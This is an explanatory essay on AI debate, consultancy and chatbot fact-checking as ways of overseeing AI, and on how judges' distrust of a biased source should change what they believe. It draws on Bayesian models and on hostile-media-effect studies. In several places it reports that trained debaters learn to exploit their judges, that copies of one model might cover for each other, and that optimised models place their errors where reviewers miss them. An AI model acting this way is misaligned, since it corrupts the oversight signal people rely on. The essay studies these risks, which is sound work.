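# Whether people accept evidence from an AI they believe is biased against them

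## Oversight that depends on an AI persuading a person

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot check unaided. In several proposed solutions, AI systems present arguments and evidence to a human judge, who decides what is true. Readers of AI fact-checks on social media have much the same job. In both cases, the AI helps only if good evidence changes the judge's mind, and people accept evidence more readily from some sources than from others. A judge may see the AI as a hostile source, meaning one biased against the judge's side, whether or not it is.

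Developers need human judges because of how they train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and those judgements become the training signal. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if these people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training rewards a model for sounding truthful. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a person can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image. They cannot perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can recognise when one is done well. In the hardest tasks, an answer can have flaws too subtle for a person to find, even with the whole answer in view.

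People can't judge much of AI's current work without help. *The cognitive science of AI alignment* (2026) describes systems that outperform humans in competition mathematics and coding. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems increasingly operate beyond unaided human expertise. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* research agenda gives the example of people who rate a model's code but can't tell from reading it whether it will run. These people need help, and another AI may be the only available helper that knows enough.

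### Debate

Irving and his co-authors, then at OpenAI, proposed to get that help from a contest. In its simplest version the debate runs as follows:

1. Two AI agents receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
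5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to maximise its chance of winning.

A single model can play both sides. After training, developers can stop at the second step and use the answer, because the contest was meant to make honest answers win. That depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not in others.

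Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. One agent answers Alaska, the other Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer. The first agent objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, so the judge switches to Alaska. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back. Both reversals were necessary, because a judge who stopped listening after the passport objection would have chosen wrongly.

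The paper uses an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, to support the idea that a weak judge can in theory supervise very strong agents. In the analogy, the judge is an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. Working alone, *H* can answer the problems in the class P. If one agent may supply evidence *x* for *H* to check, *H* can answer the problems in NP. If a second agent may reply with *y*, the first agent wins only if there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts for every *y*. If the agents alternate for a polynomial number of rounds, *H* can answer the problems in PSPACE, which are all those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

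The theorem behind the analogy is that, for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a judge *H* for whom best play gives the right answer. The *H* in the proof is chosen to suit the problem and, unlike a human judge, has no prior opinions.

A debate judge need not take either agent's word, because each agent has a strong incentive to expose the other's false statements. But the judge still has to follow the argument and let a good objection count against an answer they liked. Some evidence on how much this matters comes from AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired a model that proposed answers with a critic. It found that the critic helped a weaker judge model only in pairings where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. Debate brought no benefit when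 the judge merely summarised the objections as testimony.

### Consultancy

Michael and colleagues devised consultancy as a baseline for debate. A single expert, with no opponent, argues for one of two answers, and the expert's answer is correct half of the time. The judge can question the expert and decides when to stop. In their main experiment, people played every role. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the experts had read and the judges had not, and the experts could reveal short quotations. A judge who ended with probability *p* on the correct answer, after choosing to continue *t* times, scored log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*. The first term heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and the second discourages long sessions.

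Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, but the difference disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the experts. The judges had never seen the story they were asked about, and in 91% of debates they began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The experiment therefore measures how well people judge unreliable experts when they have no stake in the answer.

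In consultancy, the consultant is as likely to be defending the wrong answer as the right one, so the judge learns nothing from which answer it defends. The judge has to rely on the content of the argument, including its quotations, its omissions and the consultant's replies to questions. The design is deliberately a worst case of RLHF, since a model in RLHF may well be right more than half the time. Elasky and colleagues use a gentler version, open consultancy, in which the model argues for an answer it produced itself.

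### AI fact-checking

Fact-checking by chatbot is closer to consultancy than to debate, and it is already widely used. On X, a user who doubts a post can tag Grok, the platform's chatbot, and ask whether the post is true. Grok usually replies publicly within seconds. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 such requests in English to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. On 188 of the posts, Grok's verdict agreed with a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the professionals agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

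The reader of such a reply acts as a judge, but under much looser conditions. No opponent checks the bot, nobody has selected or trained the reader, and the reader doesn't have to reach a verdict. Users also choose which bot to ask, and *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that Republicans on X tend to choose Grok over Perplexity. The person who wrote the disputed post, however, receives a correction from a bot that someone else chose.

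### Biased judges

"AI safety via debate", the paper by Irving and colleagues that proposed the method, considers a case in which one agent opens with a false statement that the human judge already believes. The other agent's rebuttal may rest on premises that both agents accept but the judge does not. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by their prior beliefs instead of its logic, and the paper leaves open whether human judgement is good enough for debate to work. It suggests taking a majority vote of several judges, giving better judges more weight, changing the instructions, training judges, and avoiding questions that people judge badly. It also warns that skilled agents would learn to influence the judge's bias, which helps if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify and hurts otherwise.

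In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) suggest that debate could produce unbiased results even with a biased judge, provided the judge is willing to adjust once someone exposes the bias. But a judge with too much confirmation bias might accept misleading evidence and refuse to hear what is wrong with it, in which case a debater's best strategy is to mislead. If this is right, debate improves the judgments of people above a certain threshold of ability and makes the errors of those below it worse. Irving and Askell call the threshold an intuition and say they do not know which side of it people fall on. They proposed finding out with human debaters, since the language models of 2019 could not yet hold a debate.

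Models can now debate before a judge, and developers have begun to train them this way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a weaker AI model judge stronger ones, and concluded that debaters learn to exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them. Limiting the length of speeches prevented this in their experiments, but left debaters less room to explain subtle errors. The judge resembled the debaters in design and training data, so the result applies only loosely to human judges, but it fits the amplifier picture.

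The bias in these discussions is mostly about the claim. Distrust of the speaker is a separate problem, and it affects the three methods differently. In a debate between two copies of one model, a judge who distrusts the company behind the model has the same reason to doubt both copies, and equal doubt need not change who wins. Distrust becomes a problem if the judge doubts only the copy arguing against the judge's view, or suspects the model of saving its best arguments for one answer. With a consultant or a fact-checking bot, there is no second copy to doubt equally, so all the distrust counts against one answer.

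### The argument that distrust defeats the method

The worry about hostile sources can be put as a short argument:

1. Oversight by persuasion works only if judges update on good arguments, that is, change their beliefs or their confidence in response to them.
2. Judges discount what hostile sources tell them.
3. Many judges will see the AI as hostile.
4. Therefore oversight by persuasion fails.

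Different evidence bears on each premise. Experiments on questions with known answers test the first premise by comparing judges' accuracy before and after they hear the arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) did this with judges who held mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) did it with 507 people whose initial beliefs were right or wrong. Both found debate more helpful than consultancy.

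Testing the second premise requires experiments that vary the source label (who the message is said to come from) while keeping the message the same. Otherwise, when a conservative rejects a liberal newspaper's argument, it is unclear whether they are rejecting the newspaper or the argument.

In the hostile media effect, people on both sides of an issue see the same balanced coverage as slanted against them. This suggests that people may accuse an AI of bias even when it is even-handed. Liu and Moore (2025) raise the possibility that people dismiss an AI as biased when it challenges their beliefs and accept it as independent when it agrees with them. If so, people can come to see an AI as hostile at the moment it disagrees with them, and a survey that asked about its bias beforehand would miss this.

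The conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are granted, because "discount" in the second premise can mean anything from giving evidence slightly less weight to dismissing it completely. How much trouble a hostile source causes depends on which of four outcomes occurs.

### Four outcomes that look alike

Suppose a voter who favours rent control is 80% confident that it increases housing supply. A chatbot gives the voter good evidence that it does not. The same evidence from a trusted source would have lowered the voter's confidence to 30%.

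If the voter's confidence falls only to 60%, the voter is discounting the evidence, which means moving in its direction but less than they would for a trusted source. If confidence stays at 80%, the voter has not updated. If it rises to 90%, the correction has strengthened the belief it was meant to weaken, which is called the backfire effect.

Discernment is the gap between how readily a person accepts true claims and how readily they accept false ones, so measuring it requires both kinds of claim. The chatbot might, for instance, also tell the voter falsely that no American city has rent control. Suppose people who trust the chatbot accept 80% of its true claims and 40% of its false ones, a gap of 40 points. If distrust lowers those figures to 60% and 20%, the gap is unchanged. If distrust instead lowers acceptance of true claims to 50% and leaves acceptance of false ones at 40%, the gap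 shrinks to 10 points and discernment is worse.

Researchers need a different comparison to detect each outcome. To tell discounting from ordinary caution, they need a second group that receives the same message from a source it trusts. To detect backfire, they need a group that receives no message, because opinions can change for other reasons. To detect discernment, they need to show people both true and false messages. A study that reports only that people "resisted" a hostile chatbot may have found ordinary caution, discounting, backfire or discernment.

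The outcomes also harm oversight differently. A voter who discounts the AI's evidence but whose confidence still drops from 80% to 45% has changed their verdict, so a debate can end correctly despite moderate discounting. Discounting does more harm when many judges consistently discount the same side's evidence. Random errors tend to cancel out over many judgements, but what UK AISI calls systematic human error enters the training signal, and the model learns from it.

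### When discounting protects the judge

Whether discounting an AI's evidence is a fault depends on the AI. The voter who discounts the chatbot's evidence on rent control keeps a false belief for longer than necessary if the chatbot is right, but discounting limits the harm if the chatbot is wrong or has picked its evidence to mislead.

Current chatbots give people reasons for both trust and distrust. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, tested popular chatbots for the American broadcaster NPR on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia, and found that the chatbots mostly debunked them. In the same month, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) reported that several models gave misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims then circulating online, in some cases after Full Fact had published on them. A reader who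 discounts every chatbot answer will therefore discount accurate debunking along with misinformation.

In consultancy, always distrusting the AI is no better than always believing it. The consultant argues for the right answer half the time, so the judge will be right 50% of the time either way. To do better, the judge has to tell when the consultant is right. If an AI is right nine times in ten, a judge who always believes it will be right 90% of the time, while one who ignores it has to rely on what they can work out alone. UK AISI lists both ignoring an AI assistant and following it slavishly as errors, and measures each against the best use of an assistant of that accuracy.

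The two errors may not be equally harmful. For questions that people cannot judge, Irving and colleagues regard an honest admission of ignorance as acceptable and a successful lie as potentially disastrous, which favours a wary judge when training powerful systems. In everyday fact-checking, wariness does more immediate harm, because a reader who dismisses an accurate correction goes on believing the false post.

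## How far a reasonable judge should discount a biased source

How wary a judge should be of a source depends on how likely the source would be to say the same thing if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic. It is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

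odds after the message = odds before it × *P*(message if the claim is true) / *P*(message if the claim is false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 should raise the judge's belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 should lower it, and a ratio of 1 should leave it unchanged.

Now suppose a source wants people to accept a claim. With probability *r* it knows the truth and reports it. Otherwise it says "true" whatever the facts are. The source therefore always says "true" if the claim is true, and says it with probability 1 − *r* if the claim is false. Hearing "true" multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1/(1 − *r*).

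The voter who is 80% confident that rent control increases housing supply gives the opposite claim a probability of 20%, or odds of 0.25. If a chatbot asserts the opposite claim and the voter puts *r* at 0.8, the odds rise fivefold to 1.25, and belief in the claim rises from 20% to about 56%. If the voter puts *r* at 0.3, the odds rise by a factor of 1.43, and belief rises to about 26%. This heavy discount is reasonable if 0.3 is a fair estimate. A voter who ends at 40% has behaved as if *r* were about 0.63.

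The number *r* combines two doubts people may have about an AI. *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies*, which models how voters respond to candidates, separates them into doubts about a source's expertise (its ability to give accurate information) and its trustworthiness (its intention to do so). A chatbot that has complete information but slants its answers can have the same *r* as an honest one that has little information.

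The two sources differ in what they say when they are not reporting the truth. The model above is a special case of one by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, which Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) compare with its main rival in *Formal models of source reliability*. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, an unreliable source says "true" with probability *a*, which is 1 for a source that always pushes the claim and 0.5 for one that guesses. If a judge thinks the claim is 20% likely and the source is 30% likely to be reliable (*r* = 0.3), hearing "true" raises the judge's belief to 26% when an unreliable source would always push the claim, and to 32% when it would guess. If it would lean the other way, with *a* at 0.1, belief rises to 57%, so a source the judge barely trusts can be very persuasive when it argues against its own side.

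### When the right response is to ignore the source, or to believe the opposite

As *r* falls to zero, the likelihood ratio falls to 1. A judge should not update at all on a source that always takes one side, because its message was certain in advance. The ratio goes no lower however hostile such a source is, so if a partisan would say "true" in every case, hearing them say it is not evidence for "false".

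Backfire is reasonable only if the source is more likely to assert the claim when it is false than when it is true. This condition is hard to meet. Suppose the chatbot denies that rent control increases supply, and the voter's confidence that it does rises from 80% to 90%. That change is reasonable only if the chatbot would be 2.25 times as likely to deny the effect if rent control did increase supply as if it did not.

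Some sources might be anti-reliable, meaning that their saying something is evidence against it. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) uses this term and gives the example of a used-car dealer who says that one car is better than another, which a buyer takes as a sign that it is worse. Bovens and Hartmann leave anti-reliable sources out of their basic model. In a rival model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, the judge can consider every degree of reliability from perfect honesty to consistent lying.

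Olsson's version shows how easily a judge's reasoning can lead to backfire, where the judge believes a claim less because the source made it. Suppose a judge has no idea how reliable a source is and treats every rate of truth-telling from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The average is 50%, so the source's first claim does not change the judge's belief in that claim, but it can change the judge's opinion of the source. If the judge gave the claim a probability of 20%, the source's expected rate of truth-telling drops to 40%, and by Bayes' rule the judge should then treat its next statement as evidence for the opposite. If the source goes on to assert an unrelated claim that the judge considered an even bet, the judge's probability for that claim falls to 40%.

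Merdes and colleagues find it troubling that a judge's prior belief can decide whether a report counts for or against a claim. They also give a practical reason to rule out anti-reliability from the start. If consistent liars are rare, a judge who never considers the possibility will avoid mistaking honest sources for liars, and may end up with more accurate beliefs. This seems the better policy for chatbots too, because a politically slanted chatbot favours one side's claims whether they are true or false, which is a reason to ignore what it says about them. Researchers dispute how often people go further and treat a chatbot's support for a claim as evidence against that claim.

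### How disagreement breeds distrust

A judge who hears a surprising claim has to reconsider both the claim and the source. Suppose two judges both start with a probability *r* of 0.5 that a chatbot pushing a claim knows and reports the truth. One judge gives the claim a probability of 20% and the other gives it 80%. If the chatbot says "true", each judge's probability that it knew and reported the truth becomes *rp*/(*rp* + 1 − *r*), where *p* is that judge's prior probability for the claim.

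| | Sceptical judge | Sympathetic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim before | 20% | 80% |
| Trust in the source before | 50% | 50% |
| Belief in the claim after | 33% | 89% |
| Trust in the source after | 17% | 44% |
| Belief in a second, unrelated claim after the same source asserts it, starting from 50% | 55% | 64% |

Both judges initially trusted the source equally, and both updated correctly on the same message. They now disagree about whether the source is reliable, and the sceptical judge will give less weight to what it says next. Neither judge engaged in motivated reasoning, which is judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. If the sceptical judge said in a survey that the chatbot was biased, right after it had contradicted them, researchers could not tell from that answer whether the judge had updated correctly or engaged in motivated reasoning.

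People seem to reason roughly this way. Collins and colleagues gave participants short claims about everyday topics and named a speaker for each. For example, either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict claimed that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. Participants gave more weight to claims from more reliable speakers, and they also revised their opinion of a speaker according to how expected the claim was. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch similarly found that participants at first lowered their estimate of a source's reliability when it backed an unlikely hypothesis. Few people have a stake in cough remedies, so people can lose trust in a source without a political motive.

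A judge can discount a source too heavily by counting the prior belief twice, a mistake that can feel like sound reasoning. In the table, the sceptical judge's belief rises to 33%, which already allows for the chance that the source is just pushing the claim. If the judge first marks the source down to 17% for saying something implausible, then uses that lower figure to weigh the same statement, belief rises to only 23%. The psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper, who ran a 1979 experiment on the death penalty, made a similar distinction. They thought it reasonable to rate a study lower because its result was surprising, but they objected to then using the marked-down evidence to strengthen the belief that had justified the lower rating.

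### Rational polarisation

In that 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Each side became more convinced of its original view. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that this response can be rational, although psychologists long treated it as a plain failure of reasoning.

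The argument starts with an unfinished game of chess between Smith and Jones. Two passers-by agree that white is winning, but one thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the stronger player. Both reason well, but they disagree about a background fact that determines what the evidence means. If people agree on everything that connects the evidence to the claim, Bayes' rule requires them to update in the same direction, whatever their prior beliefs. They can move apart only if the evidence also depends on some third factor about which they disagree.

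Researcher bias could lead two reasonable people to draw opposite conclusions from the same studies of the death penalty. Alice, for example, is 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that the expert consensus agrees. Bob is 20% confident that it deters crime and thinks there is an 80% chance that the consensus says it does. Both assume that a study gets the right answer 90% of the time if the consensus is correct, but that researcher bias reduces this to 50% if the consensus is wrong. After they read two studies with opposite results, Alice's confidence in deterrence rises to 88% and Bob's falls to 12%. Two studies contradict each other 50% of the time if the consensus is wrong but only 18% of the time if it is right, so the contradiction suggests that the experts are mistaken. Since Alice and Bob each think the experts probably disagree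 with them, each becomes more confident in their own view.

In the same example, a single study against deterrence lowers Alice's confidence from 80% to 67% and Bob's from 20% to 7%, so both move towards the evidence. Their views diverge only when the evidence is mixed, as it is in a debate between two AIs. Judges can therefore disagree more after a debate without having reasoned badly.

Jern and colleagues don't claim that the people in the 1979 experiment held such beliefs. They tried 20,000 randomly chosen sets of probabilities for each of several structures, and two reasoners with different priors moved apart in roughly 5% to 12% of cases. They also tested 417 people online, using invented diseases so that nobody had a side. Participants saw how common four diseases were, judged which of two classes a patient's disease belonged to, and then saw two contradictory test results. For one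 group, the correct response was to become more confident in their initial diagnosis. When the experimenters pointed out that the tests could not both be accurate and asked which was more likely to be right, 43% of this group became more confident, against 22% of a control group. Without that question, the most common response was to become less confident, although the group was still more likely than its control to become more confident. People can polarise for good reasons, but many of the participants did not follow Bayes' rule.

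Another objection concerns predictable polarisation. Under Bayes' rule, a judge's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs the judge expects to hold later. For the sceptical judge with *r* at 0.5, there is a 60% chance that the source will say "true", which raises belief to 33%, and a 40% chance that it will say "false", which lowers belief to zero because this source says "false" only when it knows the claim is false. The weighted average is 20%, the judge's starting belief. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst uses this property to argue that no standard Bayesian account, whether it relies on background beliefs or on trust, can make predictable polarisation rational. Dorst still thinks such polarisation can be rational, but defends it by giving up some of the standard assumptions.

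The objection gives a useful test for responses to hostile sources. A voter may reasonably become more confident in rent control after talking to a chatbot they distrust. But under the standard rule, the increase is not reasonable if the voter knew beforehand that any such conversation would make them more confident, whatever the chatbot said.

### Testimony and checkable evidence

Everything so far has concerned testimony, where the weight of a statement depends on who makes it. A judge can examine checkable evidence directly. If a known liar says that 8,051 is not prime, the judge has little reason to believe it. But if the liar adds that 8,051 equals 83 × 97, the liar's record no longer matters because the judge can do the multiplication.

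Each AI in a debate or consultancy defends its assigned answer whether or not it is true, so *r* is zero for the bare assertion, whether the judge likes or suspects the AI. In principle, then, a judge who thinks the AI is hostile should be no worse off, as long as the judge can check the content.

A source can mislead even with checkable evidence by choosing which items to show. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985; final version 1986), Milgrom and Roberts asked when a decision maker can learn the truth from people with a stake in the decision. In their model the information is verifiable, so a party can withhold evidence but cannot forge it.

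Suppose a consultant is arguing that a drug works and has the results of ten trials. A sophisticated judge who knows there were ten will count every missing trial as a failure. The consultant's best strategy is then to show every success, so the judge learns the true number even without an opposing consultant. A naive judge, who assumes the trials shown are the whole record, can be fooled, and so can a judge who doesn't know how many trials there were. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between interested parties is not generally enough to inform such judges fully, but that it works better when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. If a second consultant has the same ten results and wants the judge to reject the drug, that consultant will reveal the failures, and even a naive judge will see the full record.

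Because the sophisticated judge is sceptical, it can also be right to move away from a message. If this judge expected the consultant to show eight successes and it shows only five, the judge should become less confident in the drug, even though every trial shown was favourable, because the consultant had every reason to show better evidence.

### Whether the conditions hold for an AI's arguments

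Human judges are rarely as sophisticated as the theory requires. Esponda and Vespa (2015), in *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté*, designed an experiment in which anyone who understood that the evidence was selected could easily correct for it. Essentially nobody made the best correction. The condition about prior knowledge also seems unlikely to hold in AI oversight, since people need the AI's help on subjects they know little about. A judge who doesn't know what a good argument for an answer would contain can't notice what is missing.

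Correcting for a source's bias therefore depends mostly on its opponent, and here theory is more encouraging. In *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) modelled a jury that treats selected evidence as a random sample and starts with prior beliefs that favour one side. The jury still reaches the decision that full information would support, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence. This is an idealised model of a civil trial over statistical evidence, but it fits a biased debate judge surprisingly well. Fact-checking bots and consultants don't meet the condition that both sides produce evidence, because they have no opponent.

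Adding an opponent can harm the decision maker in the models of *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019). If the parties lose something by hiding or falsifying information, each tends to reveal more when the other does. If they lose something by disclosing verifiable information, each tends to reveal less when the other reveals more, and the decision maker can end up worse off with more parties. A limit on speech length creates this second kind of loss for an AI debater, because each disclosure uses up space.

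All of this assumes that the judge can verify the evidence. If an AI cites a study that the judge cannot read, or reports the output of code that the judge cannot run, that evidence is only testimony, and distrust of the source applies to it in full. Suppose that good evidence for a claim exists 90% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false, and that a source shows the judge such evidence. If the source never fabricates, the likelihood ratio is 9, and a judge who thought the claim 20% likely should move to 69%. If the judge thinks that the source would invent the evidence half of the time when it has none, the ratio is 1.7 and the judge should move only to 30%. If the source would always invent it, the judge should stay at 20%.

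Evidence can be useful even if it can be faked. Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, models courts in which the cost of producing evidence depends on how a person actually behaved, so faking evidence is possible but costs more than producing the real thing. Sanchirico argues that evidence nobody could falsify is unlikely to be the best choice for a legal system, even when it is available. A language model can invent a plausible citation about as easily as it can copy a real one, so an oversight method has to make faking harder by other means.

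In a debate, an opponent can make a biased source's evidence more informative. If the source always invents evidence when it has none, but the opponent exposes four out of five inventions, evidence that survives the debate has a likelihood ratio of about 3.3. A judge who gave the claim a 20% chance of being true should then raise that to 45%. But the judge has to be able to tell a real exposure from a false accusation, and has to believe that the opponent is trying to expose inventions. If the debaters are copies of one model and the judge suspects that they would cover for each other, an unchallenged citation is no stronger evidence than it would be without an opponent, and the judge should stay at 20%.

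### Errors that many judges share

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Hilton and Irving, 2025) addresses mistakes that judges make consistently, such as dismissing an AI's evidence whenever it contradicts the judges' shared politics. Hilton and Irving note that systematic human error is treated as a weak point of debate in both Anthropic's research agenda and the safety case outline from UK AISI, where they work.

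One modified debate protocol assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob may replace the human's answers with his own, but only on a fraction ε of questions. If both play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors on any such fraction of questions. An argument that depends on the judge being right about one particular point fails, because Bob can overrule the judge there.

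The protection depends on which questions the fraction refers to, as the post emphasises. A judge might be wrong on only 2% of the questions people ordinarily ask, with nearly all of the errors on politically charged ones. But trained debaters don't pick ordinary questions, and if the charged ones help them win, the judge may be wrong on half of the questions that decide the debate. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters put to the judge, but they would still have to assume an error rate for those questions.

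A commenter on the post asked how anyone could measure ε on questions with no known answers. One suggestion was to compare ordinary judges with larger, more expert teams that take more time, where this improves accuracy. Another was to raise ε until the method stops making progress on useful work and then lower it a little, though the person who suggested this conceded that it was not an ideal way to set a safety margin. The original commenter also doubted that many true statements could pass the test, because if a question depends on a few specific facts, Bob could overrule the judge on all of them and stay well within the limit.

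Training can make shared errors worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper about handing safety research to AI agents, argues that optimisation concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It adds that errors may be more alike across AI outputs than across human ones, because the systems share weights, data and training. A forum version of the paper points out that debate has no good way to combine evidence from sources that err together.

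Suppose, in the simple model, that three chatbots tell the sceptical judge that a claim is true, and the judge puts *r* at 0.5 for each. If the chatbots are independent, each one doubles the odds, and belief rises from 20% to 67%. If they are copies of one model, and either all report the truth or all push the claim, the second and third add no evidence, and belief should rise only to 33%.

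## Experiments in which both sides see the same news as hostile

To discount a source by the right amount, people have to estimate how biased it is. Psychologists have studied these estimates mainly with news coverage, and have repeatedly found the hostile media effect, in which people on opposing sides each see the same coverage as biased against them.

### The Beirut experiment

Vallone, Ross and Lepper, in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), set out to explain an apparent contradiction. In a 1979 death penalty experiment that Ross and Lepper helped run, people took mixed evidence as support for their own view. Yet partisans who follow the news often complain that it favors the other side.

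Their first attempts to document the effect had mixed results. Three days before the 1980 US presidential election, they telephoned 160 registered voters. About two thirds thought the media had been fair, but of those who saw favouritism, 89% thought it went against their own candidate. These voters may have followed different coverage, so after the election the researchers gave supporters of Carter and Reagan specific articles to rate. They found no general tendency to see hostile bias, but few of the readers felt strongly about either candidate, and the election was over.

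The researchers then chose an issue that people cared about more. In September 1982, after the Israeli army moved into West Beirut, Lebanese Christian militiamen massacred civilians in the refugee camps of Sabra and Shatila. The researchers recruited 144 Stanford students, of whom 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as generally pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. On average, the pro-Israeli students assigned Israel 22% of the responsibility for the massacre, and the pro-Arab students assigned it 57%. All the students watched the same six segments of network news, 36 minutes in total, and then answered questions about the coverage.

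| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Standards applied to Israel (1 = higher than for other countries, 7 = lower) | 2.1 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Attention to Israel's role (1 = too much, 9 = not enough) | 2.9 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| Editors' personal views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
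| References to Israel that were favourable / unfavourable | 16% / 57% | 19% / 54% | 42% / 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

On the first question, where a rating of 5 meant "fair and impartial", each side rated the coverage as favouring the other. The pro-Arab students recalled more favourable references to Israel than unfavourable ones, and the pro-Israeli students recalled the reverse. Each side also expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against its own side.

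The neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students on every question, but Vallone and colleagues advise against concluding from this that the coverage was biased against Israel. American opinion generally favoured Israel, so students who called themselves neutral may have leaned that way too. Only the less knowledgeable neutral students saw a bias against Israel, while those who knew about as much as a typical partisan gave ratings midway between the two sides. The two sides cannot both have been right about the coverage's slant, but the researchers had no objective measure of it, so the experiment does not show which side was further from the truth.

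Within each side, students who considered themselves more knowledgeable saw more bias against their side (correlations of 0.31 for the pro-Israeli group and 0.41 for the pro-Arab group). These students also tended to be more emotionally involved, so the two effects are hard to separate, although knowledge was the better predictor. If the pattern holds for AI oversight, judges chosen because they know more about a contested subject could also be quicker to see hostility.

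### Absolute and relative effects

The students in Vallone and colleagues' study disagreed about which way the news was slanted. Researchers now call this disagreement the absolute hostile media effect. In 2001, Gunther, Christen, Liebhart and Chia introduced a relative version for news that really is slanted, in which both sides see a slant in the same direction, but the side it works against sees a stronger one.

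Suppose an article favours gun control, and readers rate it from 1 (strongly biased against gun control) to 9 (strongly biased in favour). If supporters of gun control give it a 6 and opponents give it an 8, both groups have noticed the slant, and the two-point gap is the relative effect. Researchers can measure this gap without establishing that an article is neutral. But the gap alone doesn't show whether supporters are overlooking some of the slant or opponents are exaggerating it.

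The relative effect is especially useful for studying partisan broadcasters. *Polarized Political Communication, Oppositional Media Hostility, and Selective Exposure* (Arceneaux, Johnson and Murphy, 2012) found that viewers were less hostile to news from the other side's outlets when they were free to watch something else, though they were still somewhat hostile. In a 2008 experiment by Mende, two opposing groups each saw a balanced article as hostile when they had to read it, but the groups' ratings did not differ significantly when people had picked the article themselves. Experiments that assign people something to read may therefore overstate how much hostility they feel towards the news they choose.

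### The size of the effect

Hansen and Kim's 2011 meta-analysis of 34 studies found an average correlation of 0.296 between a person's side and the bias they perceived. If the two sides are equal in size, this corresponds to a gap of about 0.62 standard deviations between their average ratings. In *The Hostile Media Effect*, a 2020 master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Krismer criticised the meta-analysis for its statistical methods and choice of studies. Some of the studies surveyed people about the media in general, so respondents may have had different coverage in mind. Others measured how much bias people saw without asking which side it favoured.

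Krismer set stricter rules in advance, requiring each study to show both sides the same material and ask about the direction of the bias. This left 23 studies with 46 separate estimates and an average gap of 0.67 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen pair of opponents has about a 68% chance of differing in the direction the hostile media effect predicts, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

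The gap between the two sides varied widely across experiments. In the Beirut experiment it was 2.24 standard deviations, the largest of the 46 estimates, which corresponds to a 94% chance that a random pair, one from each side, would differ in the expected direction. Five estimates were below zero, meaning the two sides differed in the opposite direction. Krismer found no sign that journals had published only the successful experiments, but found smaller effects in more recent studies. The Beirut experiment strongly influences this trend because it is 16 years older than any other study in the set.

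The absolute effect averaged 0.83 and the relative effect 0.35, but the difference was not statistically significant. Krismer also classified an effect as absolute when the two groups' averages fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. Groups that are far apart are more likely to fall on opposite sides, so this rule probably produced some of the difference.

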